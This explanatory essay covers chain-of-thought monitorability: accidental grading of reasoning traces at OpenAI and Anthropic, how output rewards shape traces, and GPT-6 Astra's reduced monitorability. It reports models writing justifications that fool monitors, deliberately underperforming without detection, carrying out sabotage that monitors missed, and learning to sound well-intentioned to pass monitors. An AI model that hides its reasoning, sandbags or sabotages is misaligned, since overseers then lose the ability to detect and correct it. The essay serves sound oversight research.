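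A trace can also mislead a monitor. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute in which GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of GPT-6 Astra's work. The monitor missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full trace. It may also have raised fewer false alarms with the trace. OpenAI's system card doesn't give the number of records or explain the result. The institute warns that models from one family may share blind spots. Plausible justifications in the traces may also have misled the monitor, in which case rewarding good-looking reasoning could make the problem worse.

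### How OpenAI came to grade traces by accident

OpenAI's proposed safeguard is to let graders see a model's output but not its trace. In 2026 it disclosed that some of its grader models had seen traces during reinforcement learning. OpenAI found the mistake by scanning earlier training runs with a system it had built to detect trace grading automatically.

OpenAI showed a draft of its findings to the AI safety group Redwood Research, and a Redwood staff member then wrote *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. The review discusses two affected models, GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant. The faulty graders scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's rollouts, but it is unclear whether that means 1.5% of the rollouts in all of its reinforcement learning or in only one part.

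OpenAI first tested whether seeing the trace had affected the graders' scores. Graders that saw the trace agreed with graders that didn't about as often as two graders without the trace agreed with each other when given slightly different prompts. OpenAI then checked its monitorability score, which stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. It also retrained GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on the monitorability score, but it did not retrain GPT-5.4 Thinking.

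In separate experiments, OpenAI deliberately put pressure on traces to see how much it took to change them. All but one of the experiments had more affected samples than any released model, and the pressure did not substantially change the properties OpenAI measured, such as how confident a trace sounded. OpenAI concluded that the accidental grading was unlikely to have had substantial effects.

The affected model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, was also hardly better than GPT-5.2 Thinking at shaping its trace on request. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that GPT-5.4 Thinking followed instructions about its trace 0.3% of the time at a length of 10,000 characters, compared with 0.2% for GPT-5.2 Thinking.

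Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI and thought its evidence removed about 80% of the concern the disclosure raised. The remaining concern is about effects too small for the tests to detect. Suppose two graders without the trace disagree on 3% of rollouts because their prompts differ. If seeing the trace changed 1% of the scores, the comparison could easily miss it. The reviewer guesses the whole run might have had ten trillion tokens, in which case the rollouts with changed scores would contain up to 1.5 billion of them.

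The reviewer also assumes that weak pressure adds up. If the trace accounts for one ten-thousandth of the standard deviation of the reward, training on N rollouts should change the trace about as much as training on N/10,000 rollouts whose reward depends on nothing else. The one-choice calculation gives the same result. Dividing GRPO's push when correctness also varies by its push when only the mention varies gives

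$$\frac{b\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{\sqrt{q(1-q)+b^2p(1-p)}}$$

The ratio divides the standard deviation due to the mention by the standard deviation of the whole reward. Outsiders can't finish the estimate, because OpenAI treats the scale of its reinforcement learning as commercially sensitive.

For example, the model might have mentioned power-seeking goals in 0.1% of the affected rollouts and received a lower reward only in those. That would be 1.5 rollouts in 100,000 over the whole run. (The review gives 1.5 in 10,000, apparently an arithmetic error.) The model could then have learned to stop mentioning such goals without any change in the monitorability score. The reviewer estimates about a 3% chance that the grading suppressed something like this.

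The one-choice calculation suggests this would be slow, because training pushes about 250 times less strongly against a mention found in one rollout in a thousand than against one found in half of them. But the calculation leaves out what the model learns from similar remarks elsewhere, and the run was very large.

Even in this scenario, the reviewer expects the trace would usually reveal an attempt to do something damaging. The developer would mainly lose evidence about the model's goals, and later models trained on that model's outputs could inherit the problem. OpenAI staff told the reviewer that they considered the scenario unlikely but couldn't share their reasons. The reviewer says the disclosure would not convince a reader who assumed that OpenAI had selected its evidence to reassure people.

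### What other developers do

An earlier Redwood Research post, *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, criticised Anthropic for making this mistake and praised OpenAI for seemingly avoiding it. According to the post, Anthropic exposed about 8% of the traces in Claude Mythos Preview's training to the reward function, and the same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A previous error had exposed less than 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training. Anthropic had also exposed traces when it trained Opus 4, apparently because it had not made clear whether it wanted to avoid doing so.

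Redwood says an audit of 100 random inputs to the reward function would probably have caught the error, which affected 8% of samples. If the auditor knew what to look for, the chance of missing it would have been 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 0.02%. The same audit would catch an error affecting 0.01% of samples only about 1% of the time. To check at a larger scale, Redwood suggests changing the reasoning trace while keeping the rest of the rollout the same, then seeing whether the reward changes.

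Redwood also reports that Anthropic relies little on monitoring traces to support the claims in its risk report, and so did not make protecting the traces a top priority. Monitoring matters more to OpenAI. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, call it an important part of the company's safety strategy. They released most of the evaluation datasets, along with code for the score.

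*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommends that frontier developers consider how their decisions affect monitorability. Roughly forty people wrote the position paper, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. According to TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026), the paper also asks developers to publish monitorability evaluations and to weigh monitorability alongside capability when deciding whether to train or deploy a model. A developer could follow this advice and still use a trace reward, after measuring how much the reward reduces monitorability.

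Developers of open models also differ in practice. DeepSeek-AI scored reasoning traces for language and harmful content, whereas JetBrains did not apply its penalty for the word "wait" to the reasoning of Mellum2's Thinking model.

### Answer rewards also reach the trace

Hiding traces from graders doesn't fully protect the traces. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* identifies two ways that rewarding only outputs can make traces less informative. The first is generalization, in which a model that learns to produce safe-looking outputs may start to write safe-looking traces too. A stray habit such as OpenAI's goblins could presumably spread from answers to traces in the same way.

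The second arises because the output depends on the trace before it. If safe-looking traces more often lead to safe-looking outputs, training reinforces those traces. Suppose the grader for the model that writes used-car advertisements sees only the advertisement and gives 1 if it looks fair. Traces that openly plan to hide the faulty heater lead to a fair-looking advertisement 60% of the time, compared with 80% for other traces.

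In the earlier calculation, the push depends on b + q₁ − q₀, the bonus plus the difference in success rates. Here the bonus is zero and the difference is −0.2. Without GRPO's normalisation, training therefore discourages open planning exactly as strongly as a direct penalty of 0.2 would if the plan had no effect on the advertisement. This is good if the model stops hiding faults, but harmful if it keeps hiding them in ways the grader doesn't notice.

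The paper introduces two mitigations and reports that they gave a better combination of monitorability and task performance than regular training. In principle, a developer could limit generalization by using separate weights for the trace and the output. The developer could block the second route by applying the output grader's score only to the output tokens and training the trace on correctness alone.

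Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood suspects that rewarding answers has already had a large effect at Anthropic. He guesses that Anthropic's models write down much less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do, and that the accidental exposures are not the main cause. He argues that training on outputs also shapes the reasoning traces, because Anthropic's models sometimes think in the output and don't distinguish strongly between the two. Redwood's review of the OpenAI case adds that fine-tuning on the outputs of earlier models can shape the traces too. The reviewer thinks that either effect could easily matter more than OpenAI's small amount of accidental grading, and warns activists and company staff against concentrating too much on trace grading.

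Answer rewards can also make traces more informative. When OpenAI tracked monitorability over two frontier training runs, the average rose in the early steps and then changed little. But on tasks where the models could manage with less reasoning, the traces became shorter and monitorability fell.

*Monitorability as a Free Gift* tests this early improvement across several model families and kinds of training data. The improvement depends strongly on the training data, including its diversity and whether it contains instruction-following data. Better reasoning performance doesn't imply better monitorability. The paper attributes the gains mainly to less varied responses and greater attention to the prompt, rather than to answers that depend more on the trace. An early rise in the score is therefore useful to a monitor, but it doesn't show that the answer depends more on the trace.

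### Astra's traces became harder to monitor

OpenAI has argued more publicly than any other company for protecting monitorability, but the monitorability of its own models has recently fallen. The system card for GPT-6 Astra, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, reports a "substantial decrease" compared with earlier models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in its reasoning trace. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without detection, and it sometimes carried out sabotage that OpenAI's internal monitors missed.

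OpenAI found no sign of reasoning hidden in ordinary-looking text, which suggests that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that some successful simulated attacks had no reasoning trace, only tool calls. Thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* says that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading trace monitoring in some tests.

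Greenblatt called Astra's apparent ability to solve hard competition problems without a reasoning trace extremely concerning. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting", as TNW reports. Both men had signed the joint paper. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) nevertheless acknowledges that OpenAI can rely on trace monitoring less and less.

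OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) suggests that models can become harder to monitor for reasons other than trace rewards. The study uses two indirect measures: how well a model can reason without a trace and how well it can control its trace. Better pretraining and some architecture changes improve reasoning without a trace. Reinforcement learning and data written by other models can increase control, although reinforcement learning on answers reduced it in the earlier CoT-Control study. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect but expects models to become harder to monitor as they grow more capable.

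Developers may still have a lot to lose from trace rewards. On a hard problem, a model may still need to write its reasoning down, and a trace reward is unlikely to remove that need. Redwood expects training against traces to affect mostly what a model writes when it doesn't have to. That optional writing probably includes remarks about the model's goals or about whether someone is testing it, which are among the remarks overseers would most like to see.

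### Language, length, topic and good intent

The objections to trace rewards apply more strongly to some rewards than to others. A reward for reasoning in one language is the easiest to defend, because monitors need text they can read, and a program can compute the reward by counting Chinese and English words without judging what they mean. A rule against all trace rewards would still exclude it. Opponents have one reasonable worry, that a model may reason better in mixed languages. If so, the reward might move part of the reasoning out of the text.

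The two sides disagree more about length. Supporters see the deleted text as waste, and shorter traces cost less to produce. OpenAI warns that limits on length encourage models to reason less, and it finds longer traces easier to monitor. It also found that a smaller model with a long trace could match a larger model with a short one while being easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the extra computing this takes a *monitorability tax*. However, the Qwen3-4B experiment with a length penalty produced traces that were more open about planted hints. The deleted text's usefulness to an overseer probably varies by model and task, and a developer can test it by comparing monitorability with and without the penalty.

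Rewarding a model for mentioning a topic can make the mention nearly useless as evidence. Suppose the model that repairs software mentions permission in 80% of rollouts where it respects its permissions and 10% of rollouts where it doesn't. If both kinds are equally common, an overseer who sees the mention can be 89% confident that the model respected its permissions. If a bonus raises the two rates to 99% and 95%, that confidence falls to 51%. A missing mention would then be a fairly strong warning, but only 3% of rollouts would lack one.

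Supporters could reasonably accept this loss if the bonus also made the model respect its permissions more often. Opponents expect the bonus to change what the model writes in its reasoning more readily than what it does. The experiments on moral reasoning give some support to the supporters' view, but they measure choices and don't test whether the reasoning remains useful for monitoring.

People disagree most sharply about rewarding reasoning for appearing well-intentioned. Supporters hope the model will come to act on the good reasons it writes down, but it can earn the same score by learning only to sound well-meaning. A monitor used after training checks for many of the same signs, so the reward also trains the model to pass the monitor.

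Replacing the reward with worked examples carries a related risk, since fine-tuning on traces might teach a model that its reasoning should look nice, as a reader of Redwood's review pointed out. Rewarding good intent is a reasonable experiment on a small research model that nobody monitors. But when overseers depend on a model's traces, supporters should first have to show that conduct improves on tasks outside training and that a monitor can still recognise the remaining misconduct.
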